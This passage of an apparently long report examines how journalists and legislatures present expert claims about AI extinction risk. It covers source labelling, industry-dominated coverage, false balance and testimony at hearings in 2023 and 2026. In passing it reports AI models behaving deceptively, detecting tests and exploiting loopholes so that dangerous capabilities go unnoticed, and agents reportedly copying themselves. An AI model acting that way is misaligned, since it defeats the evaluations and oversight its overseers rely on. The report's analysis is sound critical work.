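| Jacob Coxon | See the table above | Pretraining; formerly OpenAI and Anthropic | Left Anthropic before receiving shares |
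| Yann LeCun | "Meta's Yann LeCun", a critic, in International Business Times | Machine learning; Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 | Founded an AI company, AMI Labs |
| Gary Marcus | "Critic/skeptic of AI" in Talking Points Memo | Cognitive science; emeritus professor, New York University | Writes books and a newsletter critical of AI companies |
| Heidy Khlaaf | "Chief AI scientist" in Scripps News | Safety engineering; AI Now Institute, formerly OpenAI | Her institute presses for tighter control of AI companies |
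| Eric Xing | "Professor of machine learning" in Scripps News | Carnegie Mellon; doctorates in microbiology and computer science | Co-founded AI companies, including Petuum |

All ten have worked for an AI company or have a company, an institution or published opinions to defend. A journalist who mentions Soares's book but not Xing's companies, or the reverse, biases the report without printing anything false. Descriptions can also go out of date. In September 2026, International Business Times still described LeCun as working at Meta, months after he had left.

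### Labels that claim too much

Infobae opened its report by saying that few scientists have Hinton's authority to speak about artificial intelligence, and gave his 10% estimate in the same paragraph. His Nobel Prize for work on machine learning is excellent evidence that he understands neural networks, but the jury did not assess his judgement about human extinction. Infobae used his authority to support the number, even though it also printed his remark that nobody knows how to make such an estimate.

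Marcus and Talking Points Memo both doubt that the worried insiders know much about the world outside their technical field. The same objection applies to the sceptics. Marcus criticises "Doomers" for knowing nothing about how war works, but he is a cognitive scientist, not a military specialist. His claim that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 is therefore only as strong as his arguments for it, and the same is true of Hinton's claims.

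Marcus also treats Coxon as a good witness to what some people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, because he heard his colleagues talk, but not to whether they are right, since he has no comparable experience of that. This seems a better rule than the one in Ball's earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), where he argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Ball may be right about predictions, but nobody outside a company knows more than its staff about how its models behave in tests.

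A second kind of overstatement is describing a few researchers as "scientists" or "experts" in general. Tom's Guide named Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, asked what "these researchers" were afraid of, and then described what worries "the scientists publishing research on existential risk". Readers could reasonably take the second phrase to mean a separate scientific literature that supports the three employees. According to the summary of Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'*, "some experts" inside the laboratories "privately fear" a double-digit risk of extinction within a decade. This combined two statements into a claim that neither Hubinger nor Coxon had made. Hubinger had posted the double-digit number publicly, and Coxon had said that people express fear privately, without giving a number.

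The habit is older than this episode. CNN (2023) reported in May 2023 that "hundreds of top AI scientists, researchers, and others" had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, then named two chief executives, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. CNN's description is accurate because it includes "and others". Hassabis also has a distinguished scientific record, but Altman does not, and a hurried reader would probably still count him among the scientists.

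Job titles cause a different confusion, because a company can call someone a research scientist without the outside assessment that a university normally requires for a professorship. Geoffrey Irving, for example, was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute and now holds the same title at an organisation called Resolution. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50% but says he isn't claiming precision. His career at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the institute is a good reason to read his argument. His title adds little, because it names a post, not a scientific rank. Likewise, Khlaaf's title of chief AI scientist adds little to the sceptics' case.

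### Whom reporters on AI usually quote

The prominence of company staff in September 2026 fits a pattern that researchers had already measured. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* identified the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, then counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets mentioned each of them in connection with AI between 1980 and September 2019.

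A handful of people received nearly all the attention. The ten most-mentioned academics accounted for 76.9% of mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the academics in each country had no mentions at all. Academic standing didn't explain who was in the news, since the statistical model found no relationship between citations and mentions. Ties to industry did much better:

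| | Share of the 300 academics | Share of academic citations | Share of news mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an industry affiliation | 16% | 18.3% | 64.8% |
| Without one | 84% | 81.7% | 35.2% |

On these totals, an academic with an industry affiliation received about nine times as many mentions as one without. The modelled ratio, which allows for factors such as career length, was even higher, at about 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States, though both estimates are very uncertain. The cause isn't clear. Companies have large press offices, but they also hire academics who are already famous.

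*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) says that the "ten most cited AI scholars" take up 70% of the media space, which misstates this finding if "cited" has its usual academic meaning. The press repeatedly quoted the same academics, but the ten whom other researchers cite most received only 7.5% of the mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the United States.

Journalists told the Reuters Institute that they have little time, so they go back to people who answer quickly and speak well. Some also reuse quotations from other outlets, which one tabloid reporter described as "basically bridging the line with stealing". A researcher who appears in one article is therefore likely to appear in many. Most of the reports in September 2026 drew on a single post by Hubinger on X, so someone who read ten of those had read only one statement from him.

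Academics are a minority among sources. An earlier count by the Reuters Institute found that 33% of the people and organisations quoted in British coverage of AI came from industry and 17% from universities. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people the New York Times quoted on AI from January to March 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called people in the industry "AI experts" but referred to a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". The study covered only one newspaper over three months, and Barakat's organisation wants more critical voices in the press, but the result is consistent with the Reuters Institute's larger counts.

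Reporting that relies on industry can still be cautious. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had three trained coders read 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. The articles were generally cautious in tone and dealt more with everyday uses than with speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a similar result for newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that English-language news from six countries gave the most coverage to socioeconomic and environmental risks, not to extinction.

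Felix Simon, who studies news and AI at Oxford, has a less favourable impression of recent reporting. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* (June 2026), he said that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* comes to much the same conclusion from a review of earlier research. All these studies collected their articles before September 2026, so they can explain why company staff dominated that month's news but can't measure how much they dominated it.

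### Balance, and what readers take from a consensus

Editors who worry that a report is one-sided often add a critic. This practice misled readers about climate change for years. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined 636 articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the views that people were contributing to the warming and that natural fluctuations explained it, although climate scientists had largely settled the question.

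In an experiment published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many economists on a panel had taken each side of various questions. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at telling questions on which nearly all the economists agreed from questions on which the economists were divided, even though these readers had the exact numbers in front of them.

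The lesson from climate change doesn't apply directly to superintelligence. Balance is false when it hides an agreement, and surveys of AI researchers don't show one. In AI Impacts' latest round, 51% of respondents gave an existential catastrophe at least a 10% chance and 49% gave it less. A report that quoted one researcher from each half would represent those respondents fairly well. A debate between Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die, and someone who sees no danger would leave out the many people in between. If a report quotes only people who are alarmed, readers may infer an agreement that doesn't exist.

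That inference matters because people respond to claims about what scientists think. A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on consensus messages about climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. The messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 0.55 standard deviations, but changed their own beliefs about the facts by only about 0.12. If the same holds for AI, a headline such as "scientists warn of extinction" will frighten readers less than it changes their view of what scientists believe, which is what the headline reports least accurately.

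Research on AI news has mostly measured fear. For the experiment in *AI x risk in the news*, people rated their concern about AI's existential risk from 0 to 10 before and after they saw an article or a video. A change in that rating can show that a news item is alarming or reassuring. To learn whether the item informed people, researchers would also have to ask them to estimate what share of AI researchers hold each view, and compare the estimates with a survey of those researchers.

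### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or what Axios called "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks from going public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the industry of talking the press into doomsday stories. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks such talk distracts from data centres and military AI while executives grow rich. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* that doomsday scenarios help the laboratories recruit a certain kind of person.

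Bode goes too far when he writes that the press told the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. Some outlets may have done so, but Tom's Guide told its readers that the danger "isn't about consciousness", and International Business Times printed the statements by Coxon and Hubinger that current models don't threaten extinction.

The marketing charge combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that the people who issue warnings don't mean them. This claim fits Coxon poorly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months and employees receive their first shares after six, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He would still have a stake in the industry if he kept any shares from his longer time at OpenAI. But he called both companies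 irresponsible and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which a shareholder in either would be unlikely to welcome.

Others also gave warnings that don't help a company. Hinton quit his job at Google before speaking freely. Irving, who used to work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wants a pause in AI development. Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic, but he wrote that the company had no solution to the danger and was "not clearly on track" to find one, whereas a sales pitch would normally claim to have a solution. Even Marcus, who considers the extinction scenarios absurd, believes that at least some of the companies are sincere about the danger.

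The executives are harder to clear because they stay in their posts and have large sums at stake. In a passage quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, Coxon claims that many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. If so, they are doing the opposite of running a campaign of fear, but this is one man's account of private conversations. Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority doesn't settle whether they are sincere. Senior staff know more, but they probably also own more shares, and people who stay long enough to become senior may have been more committed to the company's outlook from the start.

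Coxon's testimony also has limits, which headlines seldom conveyed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the company would do as the pressure grew. His resignation is therefore good evidence of that fear, but not that Anthropic had cut corners.

The other claim is that the warnings benefit the companies whether or not they are sincere. Marcus argues that a decade of such talk has made the companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time somebody says that AI will kill us all. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* makes the milder claim that talk of doom tends to inflate AI vendors' claims about their products. Both suggestions are plausible, since a machine that could destroy humanity would have to be extremely capable. But investment also grew in months without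 any famous warning, and neither writer compares those months with the ones that had warnings. Vicsek and her colleagues found that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors spoke about their own tools, so companies seem to have promoted their products by praising them, at least in 2021 and 2022.

Anthropic has since sold its shares. On 20 November, Kennedy (2026) wrote in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* that the company's new investors couldn't claim that its chief executive, Dario Amodei ("Doomer Dario"), hadn't warned them. The company's value had risen above $2 trillion, so his warnings evidently didn't frighten buyers away. Nobody knows whether they attracted any, because nobody can observe what investors would have paid if he had kept quiet. He also had a legal reason to speak, as American law requires companies to tell investors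 about serious risks when they sell shares.

A speaker's motive doesn't show whether a warning is correct. An executive might exaggerate a danger that turns out to be real, and an employee who gives up a fortune to warn people can still be mistaken. Coxon's lost shares are a reason to believe he was sincere, but not a reason to believe he knows how likely extinction is.

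## Who testifies to legislatures, and under what title

Politicians and campaigners can cite testimony from an official record for years, whereas readers soon forget most news reports. The politicians who invite witnesses often have a stake in the testimony. Two of the people who arranged sessions on advanced AI in autumn 2026 were already promoting bills to restrict it.

### How a witness gets invited

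Nobody has a right to testify to the US Congress. Davis (2007) explains in *House Committee Hearings* that a committee has to invite a witness and can subpoena one who is reluctant. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, tells Senate staff in a checklist to select witnesses together with committee leaders, executive branch officials and "issue leaders". Palmer (2009) writes in *Senate Committee Hearings* that committees think carefully about which viewpoints to include.

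Both chambers let the minority party on a committee call its own witnesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) adds that the Finance Committee tells staff to seek a balance of views early in its hearings. These rules mostly protect the balance between parties. If both parties are alarmed about AI, or neither is, a committee can follow them and still hear only one side of a scientific dispute.

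The House also requires witnesses from outside government to submit a curriculum vitae and disclose certain interests. Members can therefore check these witnesses' backgrounds and interests, but no rule sets a minimum level of expertise.

The political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You counted 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023). They sorted the witnesses by type of organisation and found that partisan considerations can affect whom committees invite. Nearly all the hearings on advanced AI took place after the period they studied. The table below covers six prominent sessions since 2018 and is not a representative sample.

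| Session | Witnesses on advanced AI, with their titles | Whom they spoke for |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate subcommittee, 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; Gary Marcus, professor emeritus at New York University | Altman and Montgomery for their companies, Marcus for himself |
| Same subcommittee, 25 July 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, professor at the Université de Montréal; Stuart Russell, professor at Berkeley; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Bengio and Russell for themselves, Amodei for his company |
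| Canadian House of Commons committee, 23 March 2026 | Bengio, "Full Professor" | Himself, with claims about other researchers |
| Closed briefing for members of Congress, 16 September 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate; Max Tegmark, MIT professor; Ajeya Cotra, investigator of the Hugging Face attack | Hinton for himself, with a claim about other researchers |
| UN Security Council, 23 September 2026 | Altman; Amodei; Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face; Bengio, co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI | The executives for their companies; Bengio's title linked him to the panel |
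| New York City Council, 5 October 2026 | Four company representatives; Jacob Coxon, Alex Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of AI companies | The first four for their employers, the others for themselves |

Company representatives filled 10 of these 21 places. The places went to 17 people, because Bengio appeared three times and Altman and Amodei twice each. Marcus is the only researcher among them known for dismissing the extinction scenarios, and the Senate invited him in 2023 to talk about regulation.

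### What a judge would ask

An American federal judge has to assess a scientific expert before a jury hears the testimony. The rule comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 case in which two families blamed a drug for morning sickness for birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to check that an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and relevant to the facts in dispute. It suggested several questions:

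- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Have other specialists reviewed it, for example before publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate, and do standards control its use?
- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

Hinton's 10% estimate would probably fail, since nobody can test it or state its error rate. A flat assurance that AI will never escape human control would fail for the same reasons. Cotra would have a much better chance of being allowed to explain what she found when she investigated the Hugging Face attack, since other investigators could check her methods against the same records.

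Judges also qualify an expert for a particular subject, so a specialist in neural networks couldn't normally give expert evidence about the labour market. Committees have no such limit. During Bengio's hour in Ottawa, members began seven of their eight turns at questioning with him, and they asked about jobs, weapons, the civil service and which parts of AI technology Canada should try to control for itself. The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), its official transcript, shows that he voluntarily set the kind of limits a judge would have imposed. He said he was not an economist or an expert on privacy, and he told one member that he shouldn't be the one to answer her question about public services.

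Legislatures would still be wrong to adopt the *Daubert* test. Courts mostly decide what has already happened to particular people, while legislators have to decide about dangers that may never have occurred before. A committee that admitted only testimony with a known error rate would hear nobody on superintelligence, including people who expect it to cure diseases. But if a committee doesn't test experts in advance, its members have to test them through questions, and each member usually has about five minutes.

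### The Senate hearings of 2023

The May hearing touched only briefly on extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, read out Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind, and asked Altman about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. Asked again, Altman said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which went further than his answers at the hearing.

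Bengio and Russell were more direct in July. Russell asked how people could keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves. Bengio said that he and other leading researchers had shortened their estimates of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to years or decades. Amodei focused on biological weapons, which he thought AI might help many more people make within two or three years. No researcher on the panel argued that such fears were exaggerated.

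The Senate also heard from sceptics in other settings that year. Yann LeCun testified to its Intelligence Committee in September. In December, Andrew Ng joined Bengio and Russell at a private Senate forum whose title included "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", where researchers who disagreed could answer one another.

### Ottawa and Washington in 2026

The Canadian transcript lists Bengio "As an Individual", but he also described other people's views. He said that evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI models had left "most of the top-cited AI researchers", along with company leaders, worried about a possible catastrophe. This may be true, since people can worry about a possible catastrophe without thinking it likely, but he gave no count. Checking the claim would mean looking up what each of, say, the hundred most-cited researchers has said in public, and that group would include LeCun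 and some people who have said nothing.

Bengio also cited a "recent poll of AI researchers" in which 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. He didn't name the poll, and no member asked which one he meant. The closest match is AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, depending on the question. If that was his source, he should have said "at least 10%", because many people answer exactly 10%. He also attributed the catastrophe to abuse of AI's power or to rogue superintelligence, whereas the survey's general question doesn't specify a cause.

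He was more careful about dates. When asked how soon AI would match humanity, he said that experts disagree, with shorter estimates of two to three years and longer ones of 10 to 20.

The other two witnesses in that hour, the law professor Michael Geist and the political scientist Colin Bennett, are not AI researchers. Geist warned against "panic-driven policies", but neither man disputed Bengio's account of the danger. International Business Times later reported that Bengio had told "Canada's House of Commons" that models able to evade human control were on the horizon, though he had been speaking to one of its committees.

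Another Canadian committee, on ethics and access to information, heard from several people known for their concern about advanced AI. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* lists two of them as the chief executive and the technology chief of Conjecture, an AI safety company. The site's record of a later meeting lists Tegmark as "Professor, Future of Life Institute". He is a professor at MIT and the institute's president, so the label combines his academic rank with the name of his campaign group.

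In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged for members of Congress to hear Hinton on 16 September. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the briefing would be about AI's "extraordinary dangers". *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The three speakers Stan named beforehand were all worried about advanced AI. Sanders invited both parties, but Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came.

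HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) points out that this was a briefing, not a formal hearing, so nobody took an oath or kept a transcript. The public knows only what participants told reporters afterwards. Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, and that AI would get out of control "unless we do something". SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a South Korean report, turned this deadline for legislation into a headline that said people would probably lose control within a year without safeguards.

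Hinton also spoke for other researchers. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) quotes him as saying that predictions for superintelligence had fallen from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that "a lot of the researchers are saying only a few years". A week earlier he had told the BBC that his own estimates had shortened in almost the same way. "A lot" may be accurate, especially for company staff, but "only a few years" isn't the typical view in the surveys. AI Impacts' respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the latest one, from December 2024, and superintelligence would be a further step.

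### The Security Council and the New York City Council

News organisations labelled the speakers at the UN Security Council fairly accurately. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) called Altman, Amodei and Delangue executives, and ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) identified Altman and Amodei as CEOs in its headline. Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI", but he also cautioned against "doomerism". Neither man spoke of extinction in the reported remarks. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* used its own word, "existential", to summarise Amodei's two main worries, biological weapons and models that developers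 can't control.

Bengio told the council that "the dangers are real and imminent". His title as co-chair of a UN panel makes that sound official, but listeners can't tell from it whether the other members agree. He disagreed with the executives on one point, their claim that competition forces them to hurry. He said the race is "not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' own choices. The main opposition came from the US government. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued against a global regulator. That is a policy position, and it doesn't depend on whether AI could escape control.

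New York City described its council's AI oversight hearing as the first of its kind in the nation and the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). The Senate had held similar hearings three years earlier. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Coxon testified at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, who wants to pass a package of AI bills. One bill would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties AI companies pay.

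Menin called Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo whistleblowers, and Chen (2026) used the same word in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. A whistleblower is usually someone who reveals wrongdoing. Coxon had told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, so "former employee" would be a more neutral description of him. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) called him a former engineer.

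Speaking for himself, Coxon called it "more likely than not" that people will lose control to AI systems, and added that "it could end in human extinction". He gave better-than-even odds to losing control, but described extinction only as a possible result. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) quotes Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, as saying there was a "reasonably high chance" that companies were building an adversary.

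The companies chose their own representatives. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, but OpenAI, Google and Meta sent people with policy jobs. Menin asked the four to quantify the risk of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

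Dwyer's "I don't know" is close to Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Hinton still gave a number, which made headlines, while Dwyer declined to give one and sounded evasive. Menin could have learned more by asking Graham what his team had tested and which results would make Anthropic stop. But Dwyer was wrong that the percentage doesn't matter. A city that put the chance of catastrophe at 20% would have reason to accept far more costly precautions than one that put it at 1%.

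BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) lists 106 speakers over more than ten hours. News reports focused on Menin and the seven witnesses in the table. None of the former researchers disputed the danger, but anyone relying on those reports couldn't tell whether a specialist among the other speakers did.

### How legislators repeat what experts say

Restatements by two members of the Canadian committee are easy to trace because the transcript also contains the original testimony. Dominique O'Rourke said she was hearing "in the preambles and all the opening remarks" that AI could displace workers in two to five years. The three opening statements gave no such dates. After the opening statements, Bengio had given two to three years as the shortest estimate for human-level AI. He had also explained that economists disagree, then urged governments to prepare for the possibility that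 AI would replace a very large share of jobs within five years. O'Rourke repeated the early dates but left out the economists' disagreement and the estimates of 10 to 20 years, both of which Bengio had mentioned less than an hour earlier.

Kelly DeRidder referred to superintelligent AI, "which the developers themselves admit they have no control over". Bengio had said only that companies can't mathematically guarantee how their present systems will behave. A better source for her claim is OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of a research programme, in which the leading developer admitted that it had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. But "have no control over" suggests that a superintelligence already exists and has escaped its makers' control, whereas OpenAI was describing an unsolved problem with a future system.

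After the closed briefing, Senator Elizabeth Warren told reporters that only the last few minutes remained to gain meaningful control over AI agents that had begun to copy themselves. Hinton's public remarks that day were about AI that designs better AI, which is a different process. Another speaker may have mentioned copying, but people outside the room can't check without a transcript.

At the New York hearing, Public Advocate Jumaane Williams cited a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about how far AI might go to preserve itself through instrumental convergence, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026). Philosophers and AI researchers worked out that idea years before Claude existed. A chatbot trained on their writings can reproduce the argument whether or not it's sound, so Claude's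 answer isn't independent support for it.

Kennedy expressed concern without claiming that scientists agree. He said that AI could endanger humanity if it became an independent species superior to people, and that even a 1% chance of this would have to be taken seriously. An opponent could dispute the 1% or ask what precautions he had in mind without needing to check what most researchers believe.

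### Researchers on both sides of California's SB 1047

Supporters and opponents of regulation both pick their experts. In 2024, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and could have held them liable for catastrophic harm. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote a letter calling the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed another letter supporting it.

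University of California faculty signed a letter against the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work was central to modern image recognition, argued in Fortune that it would harm open-source development and academic research. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California then urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, partly because they saw no sound evidence behind it. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also opposed it and cited Li as California's top AI academic.

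Li's article was about what the bill would do to research and business, and did not argue that catastrophe is unlikely. Pelosi could use it to show that an eminent researcher opposed the bill, but not that scientists had dismissed the danger. The support letter has a similar limit, since someone can fear extinction and still think a particular law is badly written. Li also had an interest in the outcome, because she had co-founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill.

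Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and announced the same day that Li would be one of three experts helping California develop AI rules. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that the state protect whistleblowers. Scott Wiener, the senator who had written SB 1047, used those recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

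## Scientific assessments and what would count as a consensus on superintelligence

On the page for the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" strong public buy-in and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Scientists' agreement would therefore help determine when a law ends. This is a larger role than scientists usually have, since legislators usually cite them to support a law they already want.

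### Who would decide that scientists agree

The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, which scientists count, how many of them would have to agree, or what evidence they would need. In most countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator designated by law accepts the evidence that it is safe and works. The statement would likewise ban superintelligence until somebody shows that it is safe, but it designates no regulator. A drug company can also begin by giving small doses to a few volunteers. AI researchers could learn something from weaker systems, but they couldn't test superintelligence itself in a similarly limited way.

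The words "will be done" also require more than "can be done" would. Computer scientists might one day agree that a method of control works, but whether every company and government would use it depends on competition, law and politics, and computer scientists have no special knowledge of these.

The ban would stay while experts disagree. Under the opposite rule, companies could build superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was too dangerous. AI Impacts' surveys suggest that researchers are far from either kind of agreement, so for now the outcome depends on which rule a government chooses. The best reason to choose the ban is that people can lift an unnecessary ban but can't undo an extinction. But a long ban would delay any cures or wealth that superintelligence might bring, and less careful developers might ignore it. People who agreed about the science could still weigh these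 harms differently.

Making a consensus legally important could also make it harder to reach honestly. A sizeable group of researchers could keep the ban in place by withholding their agreement, and companies would have a strong reason to fund researchers willing to give it. Both sides would argue over who counts as a scientist. Supporters of the statement can fairly reply that a one-sentence appeal isn't a draft law and that a treaty could settle these details.

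### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, began when governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. More than 30 people write the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft goes to senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel, but the writers decide which comments to accept. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel. The countries listed include China but not the United States.

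The contributors hold very different views. The senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, but also Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take AI Impacts' survey, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a "normal technology". Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote that argument with Narayanan, is one of the report's writers. Contributing to the report doesn't mean endorsing what it says about extinction. According to a disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, or even of its chair. The report synthesises research, and nobody votes on its findings, so a journalist can't treat a sentence in it as the opinion of the "over 100 experts" who helped.

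The first edition, from January 2025, recorded broad agreement that the systems of the time weren't capable enough to pose a risk of loss of control, but much less agreement about the next several years. Some experts considered a loss of control implausible, some likely, and others only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition, published five months before the Hugging Face attack, again concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, though they were getting better at working autonomously. It also reported that it had become more common for models to detect when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

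The 2026 summary calls it "plausible" that AI progress will slow down by 2030, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. It doesn't rule out any of the three or say which is most likely.

### How climate scientists showed that they agreed

People who want a scientific consensus on AI often look to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) models its proposal on the IPCC's procedure. For the IPCC's reports, governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists chooses authors for their expertise and for a balance of countries, institutions and disciplines. The authors discuss the evidence until they reach a reasoned agreement, without voting, and if they can't agree, they describe the competing interpretations. Outside experts review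 several drafts. Finally, governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

IPCC authors use fixed terms to express uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. If they are confident enough, they can add a likelihood. In recent reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. The panel's conclusions about human influence on the climate grew firmer over three decades.

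| Year | The IPCC's conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Scientists would probably not detect a clear human effect for a decade or more |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century |
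| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the main cause of that warming |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet |

The IPCC's likelihood scale uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, so Hinton's 10% chance of extinction would just qualify. Most people would still want to know about a very unlikely event that might kill everyone. Since nobody has high confidence in the 10% figure, the IPCC would probably not give a number.

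In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes reported in *Science* on her check of whether official statements about climate change were hiding dissent. She had examined 928 abstracts of papers on global climate change, published in refereed journals between 1993 and 2003. Three quarters accepted, explicitly or by implication, that people were causing the recent warming, and none disagreed. The rest were about methods or the climate of the distant past and took no position.

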